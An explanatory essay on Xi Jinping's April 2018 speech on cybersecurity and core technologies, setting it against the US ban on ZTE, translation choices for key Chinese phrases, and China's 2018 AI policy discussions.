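# Xi Jinping's April 2018 speech on cybersecurity, core technologies and AI

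## How core technologies became a priority, 2014 to April 2018

On 20 April 2018 Xi Jinping, General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and President of China, spoke in Beijing to a national conference on cybersecurity and "informatization", the Chinese term for the spread of digital technology through the economy, government and society. The authorities released no full text at the time. Readers outside China know the speech mainly through *Xi Jinping's April 20 Speech* (2018), a translation of the state news agency Xinhua's summary by DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy now at Stanford University. AI appears only once in the summary, but people who study China's AI strategy read the speech because Xi discussed "core technologies", the advanced chips, operating systems and similar products that digital industries and AI depend on. He spoke four days after the United States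 announced that it had cut off a large Chinese company from American technology. By then he had been calling for China to develop its own core technologies for at least five years.

### How a leader's speech becomes policy

A speech by the Party leader supplies the phrases and priorities that lower bodies must follow, though it is not a law and sets no budget. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*, other senior leaders repeatedly cite Xi's "important speeches" on digital matters, and officials have to show that each new policy in the sector supports those speeches.

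The April 2018 conference followed this pattern closely. According to the Xinhua summary, Xi told all localities and departments to put cybersecurity and informatization into their key work plans. Li Keqiang, then premier, told participants to study the speech and bring their "thoughts and actions" into line with it. Wang Huning, the Party's chief ideologist, called it a programmatic document. Many of the people who would have to comply attended, including representatives of the provinces, central departments, large state companies, military units and main news organisations.

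Chinese agencies turn leaders' slogans into tasks. In February 2014, Xi announced the goal of making China a "cyber superpower" (网络强国), strong in digital technology, industry, security and influence. In 2017, officials of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published an article that divided the goal into four areas of work. DigiChina's *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace* lists these as online content, cybersecurity, a domestic base of hardware and software, and a larger Chinese role in running the global internet. Ministries do much the same with plans from the State Council, China's cabinet. The industry ministry's three-year plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* (2018), added nearer targets and some concrete metrics to a longer-term State Council plan. A speech is therefore decent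 evidence of where officials will put their effort. Results depend on the ministries, which competed hard with one another over digital policy.

### From leading group to commission

Xi had argued for domestic technology since his first months as Party leader. *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a Chinese collection of his remarks on scientific and technological innovation, includes a March 2013 talk to science delegates to China's political advisory body. He told them that money could not buy core technology, especially in defence. He said foreigners had been glad to sell to China when it was weak, but now held back because they feared a strong China. That August he told the science ministry that China should look for "asymmetric" ways to compete in core fields where it could not catch up even by 2050. In December he singled out computer operating systems and asked for a strategy, with a timetable,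 to end China's dependence on others for key technologies and equipment.

The Party's new Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a committee of top officials that coordinates ministries, first met on 27 February 2014. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations noted at the time that Xi himself chaired the group and that Li Keqiang was a member. At the meeting, Xi said that there is no national security without cybersecurity and no modernization without informatization. He also said that a cyber superpower must have its own technology.

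Xi used some leading groups very effectively. By China-US Focus's count, the group on economic and political reform adopted 270 programmes before March 2018, about seven per meeting. It usually met just before the Party's top bodies so that they could approve its decisions quickly. The cybersecurity group was weaker. According to DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, its members met irregularly, and its office, the Cyberspace Administration, lacked resources, relied on staff borrowed from ministries and fought with the industry and public security ministries over who regulated what.

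In March 2018, a month before the April conference, the Party turned this group and three others into permanent commissions. The official aim was to strengthen the Party leadership's control over major work, according to *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2021), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The new Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, still under Xi, was likely to gain staff and authority over ministries. It also took over the centre that develops tools for the "Great Firewall", China's internet censorship system, from the industry ministry. But the ministry kept responsibility for leading innovation in telecommunications, so the reform strengthened the commission's role more in security and censorship than in developing core technologies.

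### The April 2016 speech

Xi made his fullest argument about core technologies on 19 April 2016, at a symposium on cybersecurity and informatization. Unlike the 2018 speech, this one was published in full, and DigiChina hosts the English version as Xi (2016), *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*. Xi began with China's successes, citing its 700 million internet users and four of the world's ten largest internet companies. He then said that China's greatest gap with the leading countries was in core technology. He compared a company that depends on foreigners for its core components to a house built on another person's foundations, which may not survive wind and rain however large and handsome it is.

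He divided core technologies into three kinds:

- basic and general technologies, on which other products rest;
- asymmetric or "trump card" technologies, which fit the idea of his 2013 remarks that a country behind in most fields can still hold an advantage in a few;
- frontier and disruptive technologies.

Xi gave no examples under these headings, and AI does not appear in the speech. He said that in these areas China stood at the same starting line as other countries and could move from following to leading. That is plausible for frontier technologies, where no country has a long lead, but hard to accept for basic ones. Later in the speech, Xi himself spoke of a great disparity between China and the most advanced countries in core technology.

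Xi then set out four working rules, the longest of which concerned openness and self-reliance. He saw some sense in two opposing views but called both too absolute. Some people wanted China to close its doors, start afresh and stop depending on foreign technology altogether, while others wanted it to build on what foreigners had already made. Xi said China had to rely on its own research for the most critical technologies because it could not obtain them with money or by offering access to its market. But it should not work in isolation, he said, since only by sparring with masters would it learn how far behind it was. He asked officials to sort technologies into those China could import if they were "secure and controllable", those it could import, absorb and improve, those it could develop with foreign partners, and those it must develop alone.

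Xi admitted that China had put a good deal of money into core technologies without clear results, and he blamed this on spreading resources too thinly. He called for concentrating them on the breakthroughs that the country needed most urgently. He also called for turning research into products that people use, and said that a project that ended in a report on a shelf was wasted work. New domestic products would have faults, he said, but they would improve only through use.

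Xi's remaining rule was to form alliances. He pointed to Microsoft and Intel, whose operating system and chips had strengthened each other's position, and complained that leading Chinese companies did not work together in this way. He suggested an alliance for high-end chips, investment companies for core technology, and a public list of projects open to anyone with the skill to do them, whether in a state or private firm.

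Xi made his demand about attack and defence in a separate part of the speech, on security. He said that cybersecurity is in essence a contest between the two, and that China could not go on fighting with broadswords and spears while others used planes and artillery. He concluded that "attacking and defensive strengths must match". This can mean that Chinese defences must equal the attacks they face, or that China needs offensive means as well. Xi spoke of deterrence in the same passage, which favours the second reading, but the measures he listed there (standards, assigned responsibilities, levels of protection) are all defensive. He also warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost.

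Six months later the balance had shifted towards replacing foreign products. On 9 October 2016 Xi led a Politburo study session, where the Party's top leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi sets out policy on the subject. It was the Politburo's first on information security, according to Caixin's *Xi Pushes for Homegrown Network Technology to Improve National Cybersecurity* (2016). USITO's *Xi Gives Speech on Cyber Power Strategy*, an American technology trade group's summary that drew on Xinhua, lists five areas of work. The first is a faster plan to replace foreign products in critical infrastructure with domestic, controllable technology. Xi did name fields this time: high-performance computers, mobile and quantum communication, core chips and operating systems. The other areas were the digital economy, network security, national data centres and China's say in internet governance.

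That autumn more than 40 foreign trade groups wrote to Party cyberspace officials to protest such substitution plans. Buying foreign technology companies was also becoming harder, since US regulators, citing national security, had rebuffed recent Chinese attempts to buy American chip makers.

### The AI plan of July 2017

AI entered central policy separately. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) wrote in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets". The government issued a three-year AI action plan in May 2016, and on 20 July 2017 the State Council released a much broader plan, translated in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The 2017 plan set goals for three dates, including a target size for the AI industry at each.

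| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; world-leading in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and use; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

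In the plan, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and claimed that China led the world in voice and image recognition and ranked second in AI papers and patents. It also said China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips, among other things. Xi had complained in 2016 that China's large companies and large market were built on foreign technology, and the State Council was now making the same complaint about AI. It also wanted military and civilian researchers to share their results. It named risks to jobs, privacy, social stability and international relations, and asked that AI develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way.

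In October 2017, Xi mentioned AI in one line of his report to the 19th Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting that sets the Party's direction. He called for integrating the internet, big data and AI more deeply with the "real economy", meaning the production of goods and services as opposed to finance. The Xinhua summary of April 2018 mentions AI only once, repeating that line almost word for word.

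### The order against ZTE

By the spring of 2018 China and the United States were in an escalating dispute over trade, investment and industrial policy. On 16 April the US Department of Commerce announced that it was barring ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, from any transaction involving American goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) calls this a regulatory action "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions".

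The legal ground was an older case, which ZTE had settled in March 2017 by agreeing to pay $1.19 billion in civil and criminal penalties for illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea and obstructing the investigation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also imposed a seven-year denial of export privileges, but suspended it on condition that ZTE commit no further violations and answer its questions truthfully. The bureau ended the suspension in an order dated 15 April and printed in the Federal Register (2018). According to the order, ZTE had told the US government in two letters, one before the settlement and one after, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees and officials. When the bureau asked for details in February 2018, ZTE had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described, and all but one of the people concerned had received their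 2016 bonuses.

This record supports the department's account of the legal ground, but it does not establish why the bureau chose such a heavy penalty. The bureau could have collected only a suspended fine of $300 million. It reasoned that $892 million in penalties had not made ZTE truthful and that another fine was unlikely to, so it activated the full ban, which was to run until March 2025.

The ban applied to suppliers anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Foley Hoag, and to American parts that had already left the United States. Another legal alert, *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018), noted that it covered even common off-the-shelf components and commercial software. It also barred anyone from using American parts to repair or maintain equipment that ZTE already owned. American firms supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components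 in ZTE's products, including the Qualcomm chips in its phones, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. ZTE had told the bureau in March that being put on the list of banned companies "would effectively destroy the Company".

Chinese commentators connected the case with Xi's speech at once. In China Daily's *Historical opportunity to be a cyber power* (2018), published on 25 April, Liu Quan, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry, said the ZTE case showed how heavily Chinese companies relied on American chips, and blamed companies that had pursued short-term profit and neglected basic science. Yan Hanbing, of the national computer emergency response centre, said it showed that even a big, successful firm suffers when a foreign power blocks key parts, but added that developing core technologies did not mean closing the door to foreigners. Xi had already made both points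 in his 2016 speech, but the ZTE order gave officials and companies an example they could not easily dismiss.

The ban lasted three months. Under a new settlement of 8 June 2018, ZTE paid a further $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow. On 13 July the bureau ended the ban with the *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), and ZTE could buy American parts again. ZTE also replaced its entire board and senior leadership and had to accept, for ten years, a team of compliance monitors selected by the bureau (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, 2018). During the same ten years, the bureau could reimpose the ban if ZTE broke the terms.

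## What Xi said on 20 April 2018

Only parts of the speech are public. The fullest account from the time is Xinhua's Chinese-language report of 21 April 2018, which paraphrases Xi subject by subject. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University translated it within a day, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping’s Speech at the National Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2018). He revised the translation with Paul Triolo and Graham Webster for the edition DigiChina published on 30 April.

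Two more texts come from official collections. China Daily's *Enhance Cyber Capabilities Through Innovation* (2018) is an English version of the speech's "main points". It matches the Xinhua summary almost sentence for sentence, with "we" in place of "Xi Jinping stressed", so it adds no independent evidence of what Xi said. An excerpt from the speech itself appeared in English in July 2025 as Xi (2025), *Redouble Our Efforts to Strengthen Cyber Capabilities*. The Chinese original fills three pages of the second volume of Xi's *Selected Readings*, which came out in April 2023. Its editors say that some of the volume's contents had never been public before, but they do not mark which. They also made small corrections to the wording of some texts, and Xi approved every one. The excerpt may have been printed earlier, but April 2023 is the earliest date that can be confirmed.

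The excerpt shows how heavily Xinhua cut the speech. It opens with Xi's claim that the Party has formed a strategy for making China a cyber superpower. Xi then set out the strategy under five headings, but Xinhua's summary includes the claim and leaves out nearly all of what followed. A topic's absence from the summary is therefore weak evidence that Xi did not raise it.

### Opinion, security and Party control

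In DigiChina's translation, the passage on core technologies is shorter than those on online opinion, security, the digital economy and Party control. In the opinion passage, which comes first, Xi described a system of "comprehensive" internet governance in which Party committees lead, the government manages, companies carry out their responsibilities, society supervises and users discipline themselves. He wanted propaganda to unite internet users around his political doctrine. He said companies must never let the internet become a platform for harmful information or rumours, which in practice makes them answerable for what their users publish.

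Officials took this part of the speech seriously. In September 2018 Zhuang Rongwen, the new head of the Cyberspace Administration, published an essay on how the Party should control information on China's internet. According to DigiChina's *China's New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018), he wanted the Party to do more to control new social media.

Xi gave the operators of critical infrastructure the main duty to protect it and told government departments to supervise them. The official English version misleadingly assigns this duty to "Internet companies and the industry as a whole". DigiChina's translation has "sectors, and enterprises". The Cyberspace Administration's 2017 article on the cyber superpower goal, also in DigiChina's translation, lists the industries concerned as finance, energy, electricity, communications and transport. Xi also asked for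 a better system of command during cyber incidents, a larger security industry, and harsh action against hacking, telephone and online fraud, and theft of personal data.

The passage on global governance is milder. Xi wanted governments, international organisations, companies, engineers, civil groups and individual citizens all to help run the internet, partly within the UN framework. He also proposed a "Digital Silk Road" of networks, digital trade and security cooperation with the developing countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In the revised DigiChina translation, he endorses "multi-stakeholder participation", the usual English term for the model that Western governments favour. Creemers had first translated this as "multi-party". Cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state controls the internet on its own territory, does not appear in the summary. In the excerpt,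 respect for cyber sovereignty comes first in Xi's list of four principles for the global internet.

Xi closed by saying that Party officials had to understand how the internet develops, guide online opinion and use the internet to organise and serve the public. He said the Party should put political loyalty first when choosing people to run digital policy.

### Core technologies, the digital economy and the military

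Xi called core technologies 国之重器, which DigiChina translates as "important instruments of the state", and asked for faster breakthroughs in them. His instructions were general:

- build whole industrial systems, with technology, industry and policy working together;
- plan technologies as a system and concentrate on the best candidates;
- strengthen central leadership, and improve finance, taxation, trade policy, training and the protection of intellectual property;
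- keep markets fair and oppose monopoly;
- clear the path from basic research to applied technology.

The summary names no technology, company, budget or date under this heading. It also does not repeat the distinction in the April 2016 speech between technologies China would import and those it would develop alone. Xi called for both stronger central direction and fair competition, but did not say which should take priority if the state's chosen firms turn out to be the monopolists.

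On the digital economy, he distinguished "digital industrialization", the growth of new industries from information technology, from "industrial digitization", the use of that technology to transform older industries. He promised firm support for internet and technology companies that wanted to grow "large and strong", but expected them to accept regulation and to pursue social benefit as well as profit.

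Xi called digital technology the liveliest and most promising area for military-civil fusion, the policy of joining civilian and military technology and industry. He told officials to understand how productivity relates to fighting capability, and how the market relates to the battlefield. The summary has no details on what this meant for particular companies or technologies.

### The one sentence on AI

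Xi mentioned AI in the passage on the digital economy, where he called for "profound convergence of the Internet, big data, artificial intelligence, and the real economy". He also wanted manufacturing, farming and services to become more digital, connected and "smart".

This was a stock formula that Xi used at least five times in eight months, so its appearance here is not evidence of a new AI policy. He used it in his October 2017 report to the Party Congress and again that December, at a Politburo study session on big data. On 13 April 2018, a week before the conference, he told an audience in Hainan to integrate the same three technologies, along with satellite navigation and the internet of things, with the real economy, according to the Chinese collection of his remarks on innovation. He repeated the formula on 28 May in a speech to China's leading scientists and engineers.

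Xi treated AI here as something for factories and farms to adopt, and the summary does not count it among the core technologies that China had to master. The Cyberspace Administration had already made that connection in the 2017 article, where it listed AI with chips, operating systems and quantum communications as fields for indigenous innovation, meaning development under Chinese control. So it is reasonable to apply the speech's argument about core technologies to AI, although the summary discusses the two in separate passages.

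The summary also contains no warning about AI, only about hackers, fraudsters, rumours and attacks on infrastructure. The State Council had listed several possible harms from AI in its AI plan nine months earlier, and Xi discussed such harms at a study session in October 2018. Xinhua cut so much of the speech that the omission cannot show what he thought in April, but it suggests that AI risk was not among the messages the leadership most wanted officials to take away.

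### What the excerpt adds

The excerpt does not mention AI or use the term "core technologies". In the official English version of its best-known line, Xi warned that if the Party failed to adapt to the internet, "we will not be in power for long". The Chinese is less abrupt: a party that cannot get past the hurdle of the internet cannot get past the hurdle of governing for the long term.

The excerpt also lists national goals, including "balanced offensive and defensive capabilities" and, among the final aims, "readiness for both offensive and defensive operations, full command of cyberspace". The Chinese term for command of cyberspace, 制网权, follows the pattern of the military terms for command of the air and of the sea. The Xinhua summary includes none of these goals.

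The record mostly suggests that the leadership did not hide these aims in 2018. The Cyberspace Administration had included the warning about staying in power in its September 2017 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. DigiChina translated the article the same month. Xi had said in his published April 2016 speech that attack and defence must match. The excerpt presents these points as positions the Party had already taken, introducing each with "we have called for" or a similar phrase.

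Xi gave the balance between attack and defence more prominence in 2018 than he had in 2014. When he set out goals for a cyber superpower in February 2014, he named infrastructure, indigenous innovation, the information economy and security. The 2018 list keeps those four, with slightly different wording, and adds the balance as a fifth. "Command of cyberspace" also goes further than his 2016 remark, which can be read as a demand for adequate defences. Xinhua may have left the phrase out because of its tone, or only because it dropped the whole passage. The authorities later published the phrase in both languages.

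### Three phrases in translation

Much of the speech's reputation abroad comes from three Chinese phrases that translators have put into English quite differently. Xinhua's English report of 21 April, *Xi outlines blueprint to develop China's strength in cyberspace* (2018), is the mildest version.

| Version | 网络强国 | 自主创新 | 国之重器 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, 21 April 2018 | "strength in cyberspace", "internet power" | left out | left out |
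| DigiChina, 22 April 2018 | "cyber power" | "indigenous innovation" | "a great matter of state" |
| DigiChina, 30 April 2018 | "cyber superpower" | "indigenous innovation" | "important instruments of the state" |
| China Daily, "main points" | "cyberpower" | "independent innovation" | "treasures of a nation" |
| Xi, English excerpt of 2025 | "a country with strong cyber capabilities" | "homegrown innovation" | not in the excerpt |

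**网络强国** joins the word for "network" to 强国, a strong country. In their introduction to the 2017 article, Triolo and Webster noted that the phrase can mean either a goal or the process of reaching it. They preferred "cyber superpower" because it implies rough parity with the United States, the only country that clearly deserved the name. Their translation conveys the ambition but probably overstates the phrase. Xi used the same construction for quality, aerospace and transport in his October 2017 report, and nobody would translate those goals as "quality superpower" or "transport superpower". "Cyber power" is closer, while "strength in cyberspace" loses the comparison with other countries.

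**自主创新** is innovation under one's own direction. "Independent" is a better translation than "indigenous" or "homegrown" because the term concerns who controls the technology, while those words suggest technology that is Chinese from the start. In July 2013 Xi included absorbing and improving imported technology among the abilities it requires, and that September he said it did not mean innovating behind closed doors.

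**国之重器** literally means a weighty vessel of the state and, in its old sense, a precious ritual object. "Great national assets" fits both core technologies and the Three Gorges Dam, which Xi described with the same phrase on 24 April 2018, four days after the speech. "Instruments of the state" is a less natural description of a dam, and it makes technology sound like a tool of government power. "Treasures of a nation" conveys the technologies' value but makes them sound ornamental.

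### Did Xi give ground?

In its analysis, DigiChina set the speech against the dispute with Washington and concluded that Xi "gave no ground". It pointed to his renewed call for a cyber superpower and to the explicit link with indigenous innovation, and credited the speech with "notable rhetorical innovations and iterations". Its list of the main phrases contains more iterations than innovations:

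- *Core technologies as 国之重器.* Xi had already used these words in the Chinese text of the April 2016 speech.
- *A "correct cybersecurity view".* The 2017 article attributes this phrase to Xi.
- *No national security without cybersecurity.* This dates from February 2014. The 2018 version adds economic stability and the interests of the public.
- *Comprehensive governance of the internet.* The 2017 article has a heading on comprehensive management of the online environment. The division of duties among Party, government, companies, society and users is the fresher part.
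- *Military-civil fusion in digital technology.* The 2017 article had asked for demonstration projects and for work on chips for Beidou, China's satellite navigation system. DigiChina suggested only that Xi may not have raised the subject before in a major speech on digital technology.
- *Becoming a cyber superpower through indigenous innovation.* Both halves were old, and Xi had already linked them in 2014.

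DigiChina's conclusion is correct in a limited sense, because Xi repeated his policy on core technologies four days after the ZTE order without softening any of it. But the speech is poor evidence that he was replying to the order. The summary mentions neither ZTE nor the United States, and planning for a two-day conference for the whole national leadership and every province must have begun well before 16 April.

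Xi spoke more sharply on his tour of Hubei the following week. At a telecommunications company in Wuhan on 26 April, he said that China should "abandon illusions" and rely on itself, as it had when it built nuclear weapons and satellites under foreign embargo. At a chip maker the same day, he compared chips to the heart and said that a body with a weak heart is not strong, however big it is. DigiChina treated the tour and the speech as a single message, but most of the defiance comes from the tour.

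At the Boao Forum in Hainan on 10 April, Xi promised foreign leaders and executives lower tariffs on cars, looser limits on foreign ownership and stronger protection of intellectual property. In return, he asked developed countries to relax their controls on high-technology exports to China.

### One message at home and another abroad?

Brookings' *China as a 'cyber great power'*, a 2021 study by the American think tank, argues that Beijing talks about telecommunications differently abroad and at home. Officials praise open markets abroad and ask other countries to buy from Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, but at home they warn against dependence on foreign technology and call for industrial policy. The study found 网络强国 ("cyber great power") in the title of almost every major speech on networks that Xi gave to a domestic audience after 2014, but only once in six years of remarks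 by Foreign Ministry spokespersons. It infers that Beijing deliberately plays down the ambition to avoid alarming foreigners.

The coverage of the April 2018 speech gives this argument some support. Xinhua's English report omits indigenous innovation and the line about 国之重器. China Daily printed Chinese and English side by side, and Xi's strategy for 网络强国 in the Chinese became only a "strategic thought to advance the country's strength in this regard" in the English. Yet the softening was inconsistent. Two days after the conference, People's Daily ran an English comment headlined *Positive internet power* (2018). The official "main points" have a mild title about "cyber capabilities", but in the text Xi calls openly for a "cyberpower through independent innovation".

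The study's use of this speech on military matters is less convincing. It quotes Xi's description of digital technology as a key field for military-civil fusion to support the argument that Beijing may see commercial networks as a way to project power abroad. Xinhua published that description in English on 21 April 2018, so it was not reserved for a Chinese audience. Xi was talking about joining civilian and military development, and the summary of his speech does not mention using exported equipment against foreign countries. The study relies on a Chinese commentator writing in 2016 for the link between civilian and military networks, and the study's own wording is cautious ("might", "suggest").

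The count of Foreign Ministry remarks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because spokespersons mostly answer journalists' questions about diplomacy, where many domestic slogans would seldom come up.

The study's charge of a double standard is better supported. It shows that Chinese officials dismissed foreign security worries about Huawei as a "lame excuse" while Xi told his own officials to accept only foreign technology that China could control. The double standard did not depend on secrecy, since Xi's warnings about foreign technology, including those in the April 2016 speech, were public in Chinese.

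## How the argument was extended to AI, April 2018 to 2022

Between the April conference and mid-July 2018, Xi called for breakthroughs in core technologies at least six more times. Most of these speeches were about chips, heavy equipment or science in general. On 31 October he applied the same argument to AI at a Politburo study session on the subject.

### From the Three Gorges to a research system

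At the Three Gorges Dam on 24 April, Xi said that "begging alms won't work" as a way to get core technology, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for high-quality growth through developing Yangtze River economic belt* (2018). The Chinese verb refers to a monk going round asking for donations.

In Wuhan two days later, Xi told the country to abandon illusions. According to the Chinese collection of his remarks on innovation, he also credited the bomb and satellite programmes to the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks, and wanted researchers to tackle the next technologies in the same way. The comparison is weak for chips, because they have to compete every year on price and performance, while a bomb has a single customer and only has to work. Xi's 2016 advice that new domestic products improve only through use suits chips better.

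State media carried this message to foreign audiences without softening it. *We must rely on ourselves to achieve tech breakthroughs*, from China's English-language broadcaster CGTN, led with the line about illusions. China Daily's report on the tour had an equally plain headline, *Strive for high-tech self-reliance* (Zhang, 2018).

Xi gave his most detailed diagnosis on 28 May, in a speech to members of China's national academies of science and engineering. *Qiushi* printed the speech in March 2021, as the government released a new five-year plan, and DigiChina translated it as Xi (2021), *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science and High Ground for Innovation*. He listed seven bottlenecks: industrial machine tools, high-end chips, basic software and hardware, development platforms, basic algorithms, basic components and basic materials. He said that other countries' control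 over China's key technologies had not fundamentally changed, and that China could not get these technologies by asking, buying or begging. In the English translation, this last point becomes only that they "may not be available when needed", which is much weaker than the Chinese.

Xi put AI first among the information technologies that were changing the world economy. He also counted speech recognition and a Chinese-designed chip for deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, among China's successes. But AI depends on high-end chips and basic algorithms, which he listed as bottlenecks.

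Most of the causes Xi gave were domestic. Companies neglected basic research, agencies scattered and duplicated their funding, and scientists lost time to forms and approvals. The official English version, China Daily's *Make China a Global Center for Science and Innovation* (2021), includes his complaint of "a shortfall in top talent". He said officials had finished more than 110 of the 143 science policy reforms due by 2020, but resources were still scattered. He also repeated that China must not innovate behind closed doors.

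On 13 July, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's commission on economic affairs that discussed how to organise work on core technologies. *Breakthroughs in core technologies called imperative* (Cao, 2018) quotes a statement admitting "a big gap" between China's abilities in these technologies and advanced world standards. Xi asked for a dedicated system for developing them, in which leading companies would form research consortia with universities and institutes. He wanted to give scientists more freedom in their work and the Party leadership more unified control over science, but did not say how officials should reconcile the two.

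### The study session of 31 October 2018

Xi first discussed AI's problems in a letter to a foreign audience, sent on 17 September 2018 to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He wrote that AI raised new questions of law, security, employment, ethics and government, and that countries needed to work on them together. He offered to exchange technology, share data and give access to markets for AI applications. The letter contains nothing about keeping technology in Chinese hands.

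Six weeks later he gave the Politburo a quite different message at a study session on AI. Gao Wen, a Peking University professor who advised the government on carrying out its 2017 AI plan, gave the expert lecture. According to CSET, this was the Politburo's only study session on AI until April 2025. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) translates Xinhua's account, the fullest from the time.

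Xi called AI a "strategic technology" with a "lead goose" effect, meaning it pulls other technologies and industries along. He said developing AI faster would decide whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution, and would help it "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition". He said China should therefore strengthen basic theory, send scientists into the "no man's land" at the frontier, work on its weak points, and make sure that the critical and core technologies of AI were "firmly grasped in our own hands".

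Xi named two Chinese advantages, the country's vast quantity of data and the size of its market, and wanted demand from users to guide research. He then discussed at length the uses of AI in factories, schools, hospitals, care for the elderly, government decision-making, "smart cities" and public security.

| Subject | April 2018 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | One of several technologies for modernising industry | A "strategic technology" in its own right |
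| Core technologies | Digital technology in general; AI not named | AI's own core technologies, to be kept in Chinese hands |
| Foreign rivalry | Not mentioned under core technologies | AI as a way to win the initiative in global competition |
| State use | Online public services | Also government decisions, forecasting of public needs and public security |
| Military | Digital technology as a key field for military-civil fusion | Not mentioned |
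| Risk | Hackers, fraud, rumours, attacks on infrastructure | Risks from AI itself; AI must be "secure, reliable, and controllable" |

The main change is in the row on core technologies. In October Xi linked core technologies to AI, having treated them separately in April. He still ordered the adoption of AI throughout the economy, and Xinhua gave that order more space in its report than the order to control AI's core technologies.

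Bishop (2018), who writes the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, read the session as a bid for self-reliance in the "primary future technology battleground", whose winner would gain economic, social and military advantages. The self-reliance reading is fair, although Xinhua's report does not use the word. The military advantage is Bishop's inference. It is reasonable because the 2017 AI plan called for military and civilian researchers to share results, but Xi is not on record as making the point that day.

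### What Xi said about risk

Xinhua covered AI's dangers in two sentences near the end of its report. Xi said officials should analyse and prevent potential risks and develop laws and ethical principles for AI. The Chinese collection, compiled in 2023, includes two further passages from the speech.

In the first, Xi called AI a double-edged sword that could change employment, disturb law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge international norms. This list follows the State Council's AI plan almost word for word. He then cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that powerful AI could be the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. This was the closest he came in 2018 to discussing extreme risk, and he concluded only that China should plan ahead.

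The second passage is more practical. Xi said that Chinese research on AI 安全, a word that covers both safety and security, was rather weak, and that policy and law lagged behind. He asked for a system to regulate and evaluate AI, a mechanism to monitor it and give early warning, and studies of its effect on national security and state secrets. The wording doesn't make clear whether he mainly feared accidents, misuse or foreign spies. But a leader who tells colleagues the country is weak in a field is usually asking for work in it, so these passages matter more than the stock phrase about "controllable" AI.

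In January 2019 Xi told provincial and ministerial leaders to speed up legislation on AI, gene editing, driverless cars and several other technologies. Four days later, at a study session on the media, he called for "mainstream values" to steer the algorithms that distribute news. The second request led to binding rules sooner. From March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration required companies that recommend content by algorithm to promote mainstream values and to register algorithms that could sway public opinion. On AI more broadly, a government expert committee had issued only voluntary principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021.

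### What lawmakers heard about China's weaknesses

A few days before the Politburo met, China's top lawmakers heard a lecture on the same subject from Tan Tieniu, a computer vision expert and senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *NPC Standing Committee Has Study Session on AI*, published by CCAS, an Indian research centre on China, places the lecture after the lawmakers' session of 26 October. DigiChina published a full translation, Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

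Tan said China was among the world leaders in applications such as face and speech recognition. It published more AI papers than any other country, but ranked 34th by how often other researchers cited them. He called this pattern "top-heavy" because China had built many applications on little original theory. He used several figures to compare China directly with the United States.

| Measure cited by Tan | China | United States |
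|---|---|---|
| AI companies, 2018 | 1,040 | 2,039 |
| High-quality papers on frontier AI topics | 248 | 1,325 |
| Authors of research papers on those topics | 2,267 | 4,804 |
| AI professionals, early 2017 | over 50,000 | over 850,000 |

The last row probably overstates the gap because its data come from LinkedIn, which relatively few Chinese professionals used. The papers are better evidence for his argument about basic research, although the Academy chose the topics and the standard of quality.

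Tan worried mainly about China's dependence on American companies, which he said led in AI chips, servers, operating systems, open-source algorithms and cloud services. He added that no Chinese firm was in the top ten of a 2018 ranking of AI chip companies. He told lawmakers that the ban on ZTE proved the importance of "independent, controllable" technology and that China had to avoid "repeating this disaster" in AI. Xi had not made this connection in his April speech. Tan's priorities included advanced machine learning, low-power AI chips, and the software and hardware platforms that developers build on.

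He also warned against too much enthusiasm. Local governments and investors had "swarmed like bees" into AI after a computer program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and some organisations had hyped the technology for gain. He called the idea that robots would rule the world within 30 years a misconception. But he said that China's laws and risk management for AI were lagging and might hold the technology back. Xi told the Politburo something similar days later.

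### American controls and Chinese money

The ZTE ban applied to one company, for breaking a settlement. From 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese technology far more widely through its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling American technology to listed organisations without a licence. In May 2019 it listed Huawei and 68 affiliates, citing national security and alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran. In October it added 28 organisations over the repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, leading firms in the face and speech recognition that Tan had praised. In 2020 it added FiberHome, the company where Xi had spoken of abandoning illusions, on similar grounds.

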